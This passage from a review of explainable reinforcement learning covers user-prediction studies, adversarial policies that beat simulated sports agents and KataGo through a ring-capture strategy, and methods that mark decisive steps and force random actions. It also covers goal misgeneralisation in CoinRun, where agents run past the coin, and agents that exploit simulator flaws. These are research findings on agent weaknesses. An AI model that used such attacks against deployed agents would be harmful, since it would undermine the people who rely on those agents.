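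However, no group was consistently better at predicting the agent. For some decisions, no group beat the 25% accuracy expected from guessing. In two of these cases, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of its type. In another difficult case, 77% of participants predicted the wrong target, often because they expected the agent to destroy a weak tank or protect a friend. These participants predicted what a sensible person would do, but the agent had learned different priorities.

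Too much information was also a problem. For three decisions, people given both explanations predicted worst and people given neither predicted best. Those given both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

### Giving credit for near misses

Some of the gains may be invisible if researchers count each prediction only as right or wrong. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, therefore measure how bad a wrong prediction is from the agent's point of view:

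loss in value = V(â) − V(a)

Here â is the action the agent chose, a is the action the person predicted, and V is the agent's estimate of how good each action is. A second measure, loss in rank, counts how many places the predicted action falls below the chosen one in the agent's order of preference.

At the first decision in the strategy game, the agent's estimates for the four areas were 31, −28, −284 and −313. Someone who predicted the second-best area had a loss in value of 59 and a loss in rank of 1, while for the third-best area the losses were 315 and 2. Under the original scoring, both answers were equally wrong. But when Koujalgi and colleagues reanalysed the experiment with the new measures, they still found no significant differences between the groups.

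They also ran a new experiment with 86 people and a board game in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a 9-by-4 board. One group received no explanations, and seven received different combinations of three charts showing the agent's estimates for every square at each of its past moves. Participants made four predictions. Only 10 people got the first exactly right, and only 3 got the second and 3 the third. About nine in ten got the fourth right because it was a winning move. These questions were too hard or too easy to show whether the charts helped.

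The new measures showed one significant difference. On the first prediction, people who saw one pair of charts chose squares that the agent ranked lower than the squares other groups chose. With so many groups and measures, this could be chance. The charts showed the numbers the agent used to choose its moves, so they didn't fail to help because they were unfaithful to the agent.

The most positive recent result comes from *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026), a very small study in which eight experienced strategy-game players predicted what would happen in MicroRTS, a simplified war game. They gave eight correct answers out of eight with a diagram of causes and effects, and four out of eight with a list of scores for how much each feature mattered. However, the type of explanation was not the only difference between the conditions, because only people with the feature scores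 could look back at earlier moments in the game. Zhang and colleagues describe the study as exploratory.

### After-action review

People may get more from an explanation if they have to work through it. In an after-action review, a military unit goes over an exercise to establish what happened, why, and what to do differently. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues adapted this procedure for people who assess AI agents. Participants regularly stop to write down what the agent did and whether the explanation helps them understand why.

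Khanna and colleagues compared the same explanations with and without this procedure, and Koujalgi and colleagues report that the explanations were significantly more effective with it. This could account for some of the disagreement between studies, since two experiments can use identical explanations but lead people to think about them very differently. In the board-game experiment, every group answered two questions from the procedure, including the group with no explanations. Answering them may have helped that group too, which would have made the benefit of the charts harder to detect.

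*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) turns the procedure into a web tool for reviewing tasks that a person and an agent carry out together. The tool plays recordings from both points of view side by side, next to a timeline and a chat window connected to a language model. A user might see the agent still chopping wood after the team has enough, and ask which phase of its plan the agent was in. The agent in this example follows a decision tree, so the question has a definite answer, but for a neural network with no explicit plan, the language model's answer might be a guess.

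### Knowing when to trust an agent

A good explanation should increase people's trust in an agent that performs well and reduce their trust in one that performs badly. Trust ratings alone cannot show whether this has happened. The causal explanations in StarCraft II helped participants predict the agent's behaviour but did not significantly change their trust in it. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent, or that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player. If it was not, higher trust would have been a bad result.

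Many studies measure only how much people trust an agent. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study gave average trust ratings above 4 out of 5, but there were no equivalent ratings for the feature scores. *ReShap* asks people to watch clips of a network and of its readable copy, then rate their trust in each. Such ratings would need to be compared with how well each version plays.

Asking people to make a decision that can turn out well or badly, such as choosing an agent to play for them, is more informative. Huang and colleagues tested trust in particular situations, and Huber and colleagues report that the critical states used in that work improved people's decisions about when to rely on the agent.

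*Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) goes further by asking people to report an agent's abnormal decisions. It measures both the share of abnormal decisions they find and the share of their reports that are false alarms. Both measures are needed because someone who reported every decision would find all the abnormal ones but also raise many false alarms. People can also take over from the agent, and the team's win rate shows whether they do so at the right times.

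Researchers can make such tests more precise by giving the agent a fault that appears only under certain conditions. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), a driving agent switches to a different policy when a trigger occurs, such as being in the second lane and above another car. Thirteen graduate students had to identify the trigger. Eight could search for clips of situations they described, and five watched HIGHLIGHTS summaries. Similarly, *xSRL* (2024) asked 270 participants, in nine studies of 30, what a navigation agent would do under attack and why, with and without a safety mechanism.

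### Why satisfaction is a poor guide

People often cannot tell whether an explanation has helped them. All 60 participants in the Space Invaders experiment said the explanations were useful, including the group whose success rate fell. In StarCraft II, the short causal explanations improved people's predictions but did not significantly raise their ratings of how well they understood the agent. Those participants did give higher ratings for whether the explanations were detailed enough.

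A study that measures satisfaction can therefore reach a different conclusion from one that measures accuracy, even with the same explanations and participants. Accuracy also depends on the task. The strategy-game participants could describe the agent's general aims better after seeing explanations, but knowing these aims was not enough to predict which of several similar enemies it would attack. To predict a single action, they needed to know how the agent weighed its aims.

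Most participants are students or people recruited online, who may have only minutes to learn both the game and the explanation. In the Pac-Man study, the few participants with AI training chose the better agent more often with saliency maps than without. Each group had only four or five of them, so the result is only a reason to test experts separately. Even experienced players can need help with unfamiliar diagrams. One of the eight MicroRTS players could not make sense of two units that each seemed to reduce the number of the other, and the experimenter had to explain that this represented a choice between producing one or the other.

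### Whether an unfaithful explanation can help

Some of the most successful explanations, including the causal ones for StarCraft II, did not describe the agent's network. Zhang and colleagues also say their diagrams model the agent's behaviour, not its internal reasoning. These explanations can still support good predictions if the agent behaves as they imply.

Most of the generated Space Invaders frames were probably wrong about what would change the agent's action, judging by Huber, Demmler and colleagues' later test of the method. But they enabled 60% of Olson and colleagues' participants to identify the agent's fault, because they correctly showed that the ship's position did not affect the agent's choice of action.

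An explanation can help people with a particular task even if it isn't fully faithful, and the board-game charts suggest that some faithful explanations don't help. But an unfaithful explanation is riskier in new situations. People who think the chaser that always moves right is tracking the runner will predict its opening moves correctly until the runner starts on the left. In an experiment that used only familiar starting positions, this explanation would appear successful.

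### What study could settle the matter

Pairs of agents with known rules, such as the two chasers, would also suit a decisive experiment with people. Researchers would randomly divide the participants into four groups:

- One group receives a faithful explanation of the agent.
- One receives an equally clear explanation that is true only of the other agent in the pair.
- One receives no explanation but watches extra games for the same length of time.
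- One receives neither explanations nor extra games.

Everyone would then predict the agent's actions, first in ordinary situations and then in ones where the two agents act differently. If the false explanation helped as much as the faithful one in ordinary situations but misled people in the others, this would show why unfaithful explanations can seem useful and when they become dangerous. Comparison with the group that watched extra games would show whether explanations are worth the time they take.

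Participants should also decide when to take over from the agent, and their score should depend on the result. Researchers could record satisfaction separately, as in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025). That study randomly assigned 70 people to receive explanations or not, with separate hypotheses about whether explanations would help them find the causes of an agent's failures, increase their satisfaction and trust, and reduce their mental effort.

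Studies would need much larger groups than usual. Suppose each person chooses once between two agents, and explanations raise the success rate from 50% to 65%. A study would need about 170 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. With 30 per group, the success rate would have to rise to about 84% for the same chance of detection. Asking each person for many predictions would reduce the number of people needed, but only if the situations varied enough that a person could not get them all right with one lucky guess about the agent's rule.

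## Do the explanations hold when the opponent changes or attacks?

Most experiments so far have tested explanations in games much like those the agent trained on. But an opponent can play in a new style or look for situations in which the agent fails. An explanation that predicts the agent's moves well in ordinary games may then be of little use.

### Q-values against a new opponent

Q-values can depend heavily on the opponent. Suppose the chaser in the pursuit game trained against a runner that always left by the right end when it was behind the wall. In the open, this runner backed into a corner, where the chaser could catch it from either side. A new runner waits behind the wall to see which way the chaser comes, and in the open it dashes left unless the chaser blocks it. The table gives the true Q-values of the chaser's two sensible moves.

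| Position | Runner | Right | Left | Better move | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the wall | Training | 0.8 | −0.6 | Right | 1.4 |
| Behind the wall | New | −0.1 | 0.0 | Left | 0.1 |
| In the open | Training | 0.4 | 0.3 | Right | 0.1 |
| In the open | New | −0.6 | 0.8 | Left | 1.4 |

With the new runner, the better move changes in both positions, and the open position now matters more because the chaser wins or loses there. A summary based on the best-to-worst gap would leave out that position and show the chaser at the wall.

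The chaser's network would still output the old numbers, because nothing in it has changed. An explanation that reports those numbers stays faithful to the chaser but is wrong about the game. Similarly, a decision tree that controls an agent still describes its policy correctly when the opponent changes. Explanations that refer to consequences, such as an expected reward or a simulated outcome, go out of date. Global explanations can also fail because a new opponent leads the agent into situations nobody examined.

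### When good play is random

Suppose the runner is behind the wall and both players choose an end at the same moment. If they choose different ends, the runner escapes. If they choose the same end, the chaser makes the catch 75% of the time on the left and 50% of the time on the right. The chaser's expected rewards are:

| | Runner leaves left | Runner leaves right |
|---|---|---|
| Chaser goes left | 0.5 | −1 |
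| Chaser goes right | −1 | 0 |

If the chaser goes left with probability p, its expected payoff is 1.5p − 1 against a runner who leaves left and −p against one who leaves right. These payoffs are equal at p = 0.4, where the chaser's expected payoff is −0.4 and it catches the runner in 30% of games. At any other value of p, the runner has a reply that lowers the chaser's payoff further. The runner's best policy is also to go left 40% of the time. The two policies form a Nash equilibrium, which means neither player can gain by changing its policy alone.

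At this equilibrium, both of the chaser's moves have a Q-value of −0.4. Because the gap between them is zero, the importance rules would rate this moment as unimportant, even though the chaser's probabilities are its only protection against a clever runner. A useful explanation would give the probabilities and show what the runner could gain if they were different.

Prediction tests have to change too. Even someone who fully understood this chaser could predict its move only 60% of the time, by always answering "right". Researchers could instead ask people how likely each move is and compare their answers with the agent's choices over many repeats.

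The exploitability of a policy is how much more the best possible opponent scores against it than an opponent would score if both sides played perfectly. Against the chaser that always goes left, the runner scores 1 instead of 0.4, so the exploitability is 0.6. Nobody can calculate this for a game as large as Go, but researchers can train an opponent to beat one particular agent. The agent is at least as exploitable as that opponent's results show.

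### Adversarial policies in simulated sports

An opponent trained in this way is called an adversarial policy, and the agent it attacks is the victim. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained such opponents for simulated robots in two kinds of sumo wrestling, a penalty shoot-out, and a game where a runner must get past a blocker. The victims had trained through self-play for at least 680 million time steps, and the adversaries trained for less than 3% as long. Because a victim's policy is fixed, the adversary can treat it as part of the environment and learn to beat it through ordinary reinforcement learning. The adversaries could observe the victim's actions but not its network.

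The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. In humanoid sumo, where a player who falls loses, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of cases when it tried to tackle the adversary, but the adversary did worse than normal opponents against two other victims.

Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain the runner's failure. Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker by replacing the runner's readings of the blocker's position with fixed, typical values.

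| | Normal blocker wins | Adversarial blocker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Runner sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Runner cannot see the blocker | 78% | 1% at most |

The runner normally benefits from seeing its opponent, but against the adversary it does far better when it cannot see its opponent. This is strong evidence that the adversary wins by influencing what the runner observes. The experiment follows the same principle as Debrief.

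The researchers also recorded activations in the victims' networks during games against a normal opponent, fitted a statistical model to them, and calculated how probable the activations in other games were under that model. Games against the adversary produced the least probable activations. Random opponents produced activations that were only slightly more probable, even though those opponents almost never beat the runner. Unusual activations could therefore be a sign that a victim is in an unfamiliar situation, but they don't explain why it falls.

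Training the runner further against the adversarial blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runner, they found a new adversary that won at least as often as the first. It lay on the ground and tripped the runner. Explaining the first failure as a bad reaction to the sight of the blocker's body would not have accounted for the second.

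### The attacks on KataGo

The sports agents played below human level, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays far better than any person. It learned through self-play and chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training.

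The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. It won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search and 97% of games when KataGo's search made 4,096 visits to positions per move. At ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games. The adversary loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games.

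For most of a typical losing game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. Reporting this estimate would have misled readers about the position, even though it accurately reflected the network's evaluation.

Wang and colleagues looked for where the misjudgement arises by comparing the network's activations in two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The activations were similar up to layer 25 and clearly different in a few channels of layer 26. Training KataGo against the attack changed the same channels. These results suggest where the error arises, but they don't explain what the network computes wrongly. A stronger test would be to edit these channels, as Hilton and colleagues edited their CoinRun agent, and see whether KataGo then defends the ring.

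KataGo's developer proposed that the weakness may come from the program's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. The network may have learned a local rule for deciding whether a group of stones is safe, and this rule may fail for large rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested part of this idea by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can directly relate distant parts of the board. With a large amount of search, the program played at the level of top professionals, but it lost 78% of games to an adapted ring attack. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined the two types of network. Tseng and colleagues report that this made the program more robust but still vulnerable.

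Convolution therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though a much deeper transformer might behave differently. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because training gives a program little pressure to correct a blind spot that all its opponents share. They inferred this mainly by ruling out the alternative, so it needs a direct test, such as training a similar program against a varied population of opponents.

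They also tried to remove the weakness through training:

- KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training games. A new ring attack still won 56% of games against the resulting program, even at 65,536 visits per move.
- The researchers alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games at 512 visits per move but only 4% at 4,096.

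All the attacks in the nine rounds used rings, with differences that people found subtle. "KataGo misjudges large rings" is therefore a better explanation than a list of losing moves, because it covers attacks that nobody had seen when the weakness was first described. But it does not cover another adversary, which won 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones where a rule against repeating positions stopped it from recapturing. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cited the attacks on KataGo as evidence that such programs are imperfect.

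### Whether an explanation found the weakness first

In both the sports games and Go, researchers found the attack first and studied the victim's network afterwards. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before the attack.

The usual methods would probably have missed the ring weakness. Policy summaries show only states that the agent visits, and large rings seem to have been rare in KataGo's self-play. Even if a ring had appeared, a program that rates every move as winning gives all its moves similar values, so a rule that selects states by the gap between the best and worst moves would skip the position. Saliency maps and counterfactual states need someone to choose a position first.

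A researcher has to choose which concept a probe tests for. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* examined how another program, Leela Zero, reads ladders, a pattern that Go players teach to beginners. Leela Zero is also vulnerable to the ring attack, but a probe for ladders would not be expected to reveal this.

Greydanus and colleagues' explanation led them to claim that their Pong agent had overfitted to its opponent. This untested claim is the closest thing to an early warning from an explanation. Tosch and colleagues showed that their Amidar agent relied on fixed enemy paths without training an adversary, but they found this by testing the agent rather than by explaining it.

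### Finding the steps that decide a game

Some methods try to identify the moments that decided a game's result, which could show where an agent is vulnerable. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) does this without access to the agent's network. It trains a second model on many recorded games to predict each game's final reward from its states and actions. This model turns each time step into a number, taking into account how steps relate within and across games. Its prediction is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the weights show how much each step matters.

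In the basic version, the weights are the same for every game, so step 30 has the same weight whether or not the agent was in danger at that point. This makes sense only if games unfold in similar ways. The method can adjust for a particular game by adding steps that are closely correlated with the important ones.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, instead learn importance by experiment. They train a second network, the mask, to decide at each step whether to leave the agent's action alone or replace it with a random one. The mask's goal is to minimise

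|η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|

where η is the expected total reward. A mask that never interfered would achieve this perfectly, so the training also rewards it for replacing more actions. It learns to interfere only where this does little harm, and the steps it leaves alone are the important ones.

Suppose the chaser in the pursuit game has an expected reward of 0.6. If random moves at the start of the game reduce it to 0.58 and random moves near the wall reduce it to 0, the mask will learn to use random moves at the start but not near the wall. Across ten games, the masked agents' total rewards differed from the originals' by 5% on average and 15% at most.

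Both teams tested their explanations by replaying a recorded game up to a run of steps marked as important, making the agent act at random during the run, and then letting it finish the game normally. Guo and colleagues score the result as

ln(share of the game that the run takes up) − ln(change in reward as a share of the largest possible change)

If the run covers 5% of the game and changes the reward by half the maximum, the score is −2.3. If it covers 20% and changes the reward by a tenth of the maximum, the score is 0.7. A lower score is better because it means the run had a larger effect for its length. Cheng and colleagues reverse the scores, so higher is better in their results.

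StateMask scored best in all ten games, but it had an advantage because the test uses the same kind of random action that the mask trained with. The test also measures only the harm done by random actions. Like the best-to-worst rule, it can mark a moment as important when the agent has several good options and a few disastrous ones. At the wall, where the chaser should vary its moves, random actions may do no harm against the current runner but a great deal against one that adapts.

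### Using the marked steps to defeat and repair agents

Both teams then forced agents to act at random at the steps their methods had marked. The table shows how much the agent's win rate changed, in percentage points, in the games from *StateMask*'s main comparison.

| Game | EDGE | StateMask |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | −63.0 | −84.9 |
| Runner and blocker | −2.6 | −35.9 |
| Connect 4 | −33.3 | −35.4 |
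| DouDizhu (a card game) | −0.3 | −29.9 |
| StarCraft II | −70.0 | −83.0 |

Guo and colleagues' own paper reports a fall of 35.1 points for EDGE in the runner game, not 2.6, which makes the comparison less clear. The number of steps was chosen differently in the two papers, which may account for some of the gap. Neither comparison includes steps chosen at random, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage depends on choosing the right ones. In Pong, random actions at the steps with the highest estimated state value lowered the win rate by only 0.4 points, which is some evidence that the choice of steps matters in that game.

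An ordinary opponent also could not carry out this attack, because it requires control of the agent's actions. It shows when mistakes would be harmful, but not how an opponent could cause them. KataGo's adversary had no such control, so it had to find moves that led KataGo to make mistakes.

To repair agents, Guo and colleagues replayed lost games and tried random actions at the marked steps. They stored the actions that turned a loss into a win, and the agent reused them when it reached nearly the same state. Cheng and colleagues retrained the agent from the start of the marked steps. The agents improved by only 1.2 to 2.9 percentage points with EDGE and 0.5 to 2.4 with StateMask in the games each main paper reports.

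EDGE produced a larger improvement for a runner facing the adversarial blocker. In games the runner lost, EDGE gave the most weight to steps when the blocker was falling to the ground. When Guo and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner at those steps, the runner's win rate rose by 35.3 points. Hiding the blocker at steps chosen by four other methods raised the win rate by 8.5 to 25.4 points, so part of EDGE's gain came from its choice of steps.

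However, the researchers already knew about the attack, and Gleave and colleagues had shown that hiding the blocker from the runner defends against it but makes the runner worse against normal blockers. Such a repair should therefore be tested against both adversarial and normal blockers.

Cheng and colleagues also asked 41 people which method's marked steps best matched their intuition about a penalty shoot-out. Of these, 71% chose StateMask for a strong agent and 59% for a weaker one. This is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful to how the agent makes decisions. Intuition is a poor guide to an agent that falls over when its opponent lies down.

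### Attacks on the explanation itself

An attacker may also target the explanation. Huai, Sun and colleagues (2020) point out in *Malicious Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning Interpretations* that explanation methods for agents assume a reliable and secure environment. If an attacker can influence the inputs to the agent or the explanation method, the explanation may be misleading even though the method works as designed. Someone who relies on a saliency map to decide when to take over from an agent could then be reassured when they should take over.

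An accurate explanation can also help an opponent, which can use it to predict the agent's next move just as a user can. The chaser that goes left 40% of the time is protected against this, because a runner that knows the probabilities gains nothing as long as it cannot see each random choice in advance.

### Air combat and computer networks

*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that divides control of simulated combat aircraft between two levels. A commander network gives each aircraft an order, and separate networks for fighting and escaping fly the aircraft. The researchers say that analysing these parts makes the system explainable. For instance, when an aircraft turns away, a user could check whether it was under orders to escape.

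The commander's order is a faithful part of the explanation because it determines which network flies the aircraft. It does not explain why the commander gave it or why the aircraft turned left instead of right. Researchers could check the explanation directly by changing the order to see whether the aircraft's behaviour changes as expected, then moving an enemy to see whether the commander's order changes.

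The simulation is also simple. The aircraft stay at one altitude and fight at close range, and the agents have perfect information. Selmonaj and colleagues train the agents against a range of earlier policies, partly to stop them from overfitting to one opponent's strategy. The attacks on KataGo are a reason to test whether this works, using an adversary trained specifically to defeat the agents.

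*Unveiling the Black Box* (Goel, Moore and colleagues, 2025) studies attacking agents in CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator of company networks. An agent might keep making connections that earn reward without advancing the attack, and its total reward would not reveal this. The researchers therefore explain how the agent's behaviour develops during training by tracking its Q-values, the errors in its predictions, the past experiences it learns from most often, and the balance between trying new actions and repeating familiar ones.

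Goel and colleagues tested the approach in simulated networks of increasing size and with two training methods, one value-based and one policy-based. They found that a common technique, which makes the agent relearn more often from surprising experiences, can harm learning in large networks. This is useful to developers, but the approach explains how the agent came to prefer certain actions, not what in the current network led it to choose one. They acknowledge that they have not tested the approach with security practitioners and that it currently covers only single agents. It therefore provides no evidence about a defender that adapts.

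*RICE* (2024) builds on StateMask to improve agents in several tasks, including CAGE Challenge 2, a simulated network-defence competition. It reports that its explanations are about as faithful as StateMask's but take less training to produce, and that it improves agents more than earlier methods did. As with the game agents, a higher score against the simulator's attackers does not show that the defender would withstand an attacker trained to exploit it.

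### A test with hidden weaknesses

Researchers could test whether explanations hold when the opponent changes by producing them from games against familiar opponents and then leaving them unchanged. People or programs would use the explanations to predict the agent's action probabilities against familiar opponents, opponents with a new style, and an adversary trained to defeat the agent. A comparison group would make the same predictions without explanations. If the explanations improved predictions only for familiar opponents, they would describe the agent's habits against those opponents rather than the rule it follows.

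A separate contest is needed to test whether explanations can find weaknesses before other methods do. Researchers could create agents with a known blind spot, for instance by training them against opponents that never use a particular tactic, and mix them with agents without one. One team would examine the agents using explanations, another would train adversaries against them, and a third would play them against varied opponents. The teams would have the same time and computing power, and would not know which agents were flawed. To succeed, the explanation team would need to name the tactic that defeats each flawed agent before the other teams found it, with few false alarms.

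## Do explanations found in a simulator hold outside it?

Developers intend some simulated agents for use outside the simulator, such as flying aircraft or defending a company's network. An explanation found in the simulator can fail there in two ways. It may describe the simulated agent correctly, but the agent acts differently outside. Or the method that produced the explanation may need something only a simulator offers, such as restarting from the same moment hundreds of times, so nobody can repeat or check the explanation in the new setting.

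*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) argues that no simulator is perfect and that the gap between simulation and reality consists of many smaller ones. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) sorts these into differences in what the agent observes, what its actions do, which state follows and what reward it receives. Which differences matter depends on the explanation. A saliency map depends on the images the agent receives, a simulated outcome depends on which state follows an action, and a Q-value can depend on all four.

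Even a readable policy can mislead people outside the simulator. Suppose a combat agent's decision tree has the rule "fire when the distance reading falls below 1,000 metres". In the simulator, the reading equals the true distance. On an aircraft whose sensor overestimates distance by 10%, the agent doesn't fire until the true distance is about 909 metres. The tree still describes how the agent responds to the reading, but a pilot who took the rule to mean true distance would expect the shot too early, at 1,000 metres.

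### Tactics that exploit the simulator

Agents learn whatever earns reward, including tactics that work only because of a flaw in the simulator. The Pong agent's "kill shot" probably relied on an opponent that moved predictably, and the Amidar agent in Toybox relied on enemies that followed fixed loops. Dan Javorsek, who managed DARPA's air-combat programme, blames this problem for earlier failures to move agents into the real world. In The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA's Virtual Dogfights*, he says some solutions were "over-reliant on digital artifacts from the simulation environment".

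Suppose simulated aircraft lose less speed in a hard turn than real ones. An agent might learn to turn hard at the start of every fight, and comparing simulated outcomes would correctly show that turning hard points the aircraft at the opponent sooner. In a real aircraft, the same network would still turn hard but end up slow and exposed.

A better explanation would be that the tactic works only if the aircraft loses little speed when it turns. Engineers could then measure that speed loss in flight. But saliency maps and counterfactual states would not reveal this dependence, because they vary what the agent observes, not the physics. Researchers would have to change the simulator's physics and run the agent again.

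### Goals that training cannot tell apart

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun on levels where the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

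Success rates can hide the problem. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent often picked up the coin in passing, so the small difference may only mean that it was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues also describe how to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour:

η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) η(R)

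Here η(R) is the prior probability of a goal R, τ is the path the agent took, and p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent with that goal would take it. Suppose "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" both start at 50%. In the training levels, both goals lead to the same path, so observing more of these levels leaves the probabilities unchanged. Then the agent runs past a coin in the middle of a level. If a coin-seeking agent would do this 5% of the time and an end-seeking agent 90% of the time, the probability of "reach the right-hand end" rises to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.05), or about 95%.

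Moving the coin revealed the agent's goal without changing it, so the explanation "it is going for the coin" was false even in the simulator. No training level could have exposed this error.

The researchers' explanations gave a partial warning. Gradient maps of the agent's state-value estimate highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, but someone who expected the agent to pursue the coin could have taken any highlighting of it as confirmation. A comparison of 950 images gave clearer evidence. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference.

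The value estimate was also a poor guide to the policy. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. The policy had learned to move right, while the estimate had learned to rate being at the wall highly. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the estimate would have led readers to predict the wrong action. A saliency map of the policy might not have helped either, because "right" is a direction, not an object on the screen.

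Two other games produced similar failures:

- An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.
- An agent earned reward only for opening chests, which required keys. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it even tried to reach the keys shown in its inventory display.

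Explanations of an agent's skills may therefore transfer even when explanations of its goal do not. For example, "it jumped to avoid the enemy" can still be true on a level where "it ran right to get the coin" is clearly false.

### The same policy on simulated and real images

The most direct comparison comes from Duckietown, a miniature road system for small robot cars. In *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three driving policies entirely in simulation: one with ordinary training, one with randomly varied images, and one with their own method, XFD. The table shows the average distance each policy drove over ten lane-following runs on each of two simulated layouts and the two matching physical ones.

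| Policy | Simulated distance | Real distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.50 | 1.07 |
| Randomly varied images | 9.82 | 3.49 |
| XFD | 11.06 | 9.95 |

Yao and colleagues then made saliency maps of all three policies on simulated and real camera images. On the real images, the highlighted areas for the ordinary policy moved partly away from the lane. Those for the second policy were scattered and included background, while those for XFD stayed on the lane boundaries and the shape of the road. XFD had the steadiest maps and also drove furthest.

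This result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited to a few example images compared by eye, with no score for how closely the maps agree. XFD's training also used saliency maps to guide the policy, which may partly explain why its maps are steady.

The maps also don't show whether a pixel's contributions to the two wheel commands are positive or negative, because the method adds up only their sizes. A lane marking that made the car steer left in simulation and right on a real road could therefore look the same on both maps.

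Other comparisons provide even less detail. *Sim-to-real reinforcement learning applied to end-to-end vehicle control* (2020) includes maps of Duckietown policies that mark the lane in both simulated and real images, but only as illustrations. *SIM2REALVIZ* (2021) presents a tool for comparing a robot's decisions in the two settings and applies it to locating the robot. Few papers directly compare one policy's explanations in simulation and in reality, and those that do don't measure how well the explanations agree.

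### Tools that stay behind in the simulator

Explaining what an agent would do if it observed something else requires only the agent and a recorded observation, as with Johnson's Debrief. Explaining what would happen next requires knowing how the environment would respond.

| Method | What still works on recorded real data | What needs a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps by blurring | Blurring a recorded image | Removing an object and redrawing a valid scene |
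| HIGHLIGHTS clips | Choosing clips by the agent's Q-values | Nothing |
| Generated counterfactual images | Checking the agent's response | Checking whether play can reach the changed state |
| RACCER and DISAGREEMENTS | Finding moments when two agents would choose differently | Returning to a moment and playing on |
| StateMask | Applying a mask that has already been trained | Training the mask with random actions |
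| Decision trees | Comparing the tree's actions with the agent's | Letting the tree play to collect new training data |

If an agent has a memory, engineers have to save that memory at each moment along with the recorded image, or rerun the whole recording up to the moment they want to explain.

The remaining tests may be possible outside a simulator but are often too expensive or dangerous. In air combat, each of the 300 rounds in RACCER's search would require returning two aircraft to the same positions and speeds. StateMask would make a real aircraft act at random to find out when random actions are harmful.

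Training on a real robot is just as impractical. *SIM2REALVIZ* points out that reinforcement learning can take hundreds of millions or even billions of interactions. The agent in *CoinRun* trained for 200 million time steps, which would take a robot making ten decisions a second about 231 days without a break.

Engineers could instead load a recorded real situation into the simulator and explore the alternatives there. This would make most of the tools usable again, but any errors in the simulator's physics or opponents would affect the results. For example, if the agent turned left in a recorded flight, the recording would show what happened next, but engineers would have to rely on the simulator to see what might have happened after a right turn.

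### Learned agents in the X-62A

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which began in 2019, took learned agents from simulated dogfights to a real fighter aircraft. In August 2020, eight teams entered agents in simulated F-16 dogfights, and the winning agent then beat an experienced pilot 5–0 in a simulator. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022) describes a plan to move from simulation to small drones and then to full-size aircraft.

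DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the programme skipped the drones. In December 2022, agents from four developers flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, with a safety pilot on board. The opponents and weapons were still simulated. The programme's manager reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". The announcement does not describe these differences, and an engineer would need to know them to judge which explanations from the simulator still applied.

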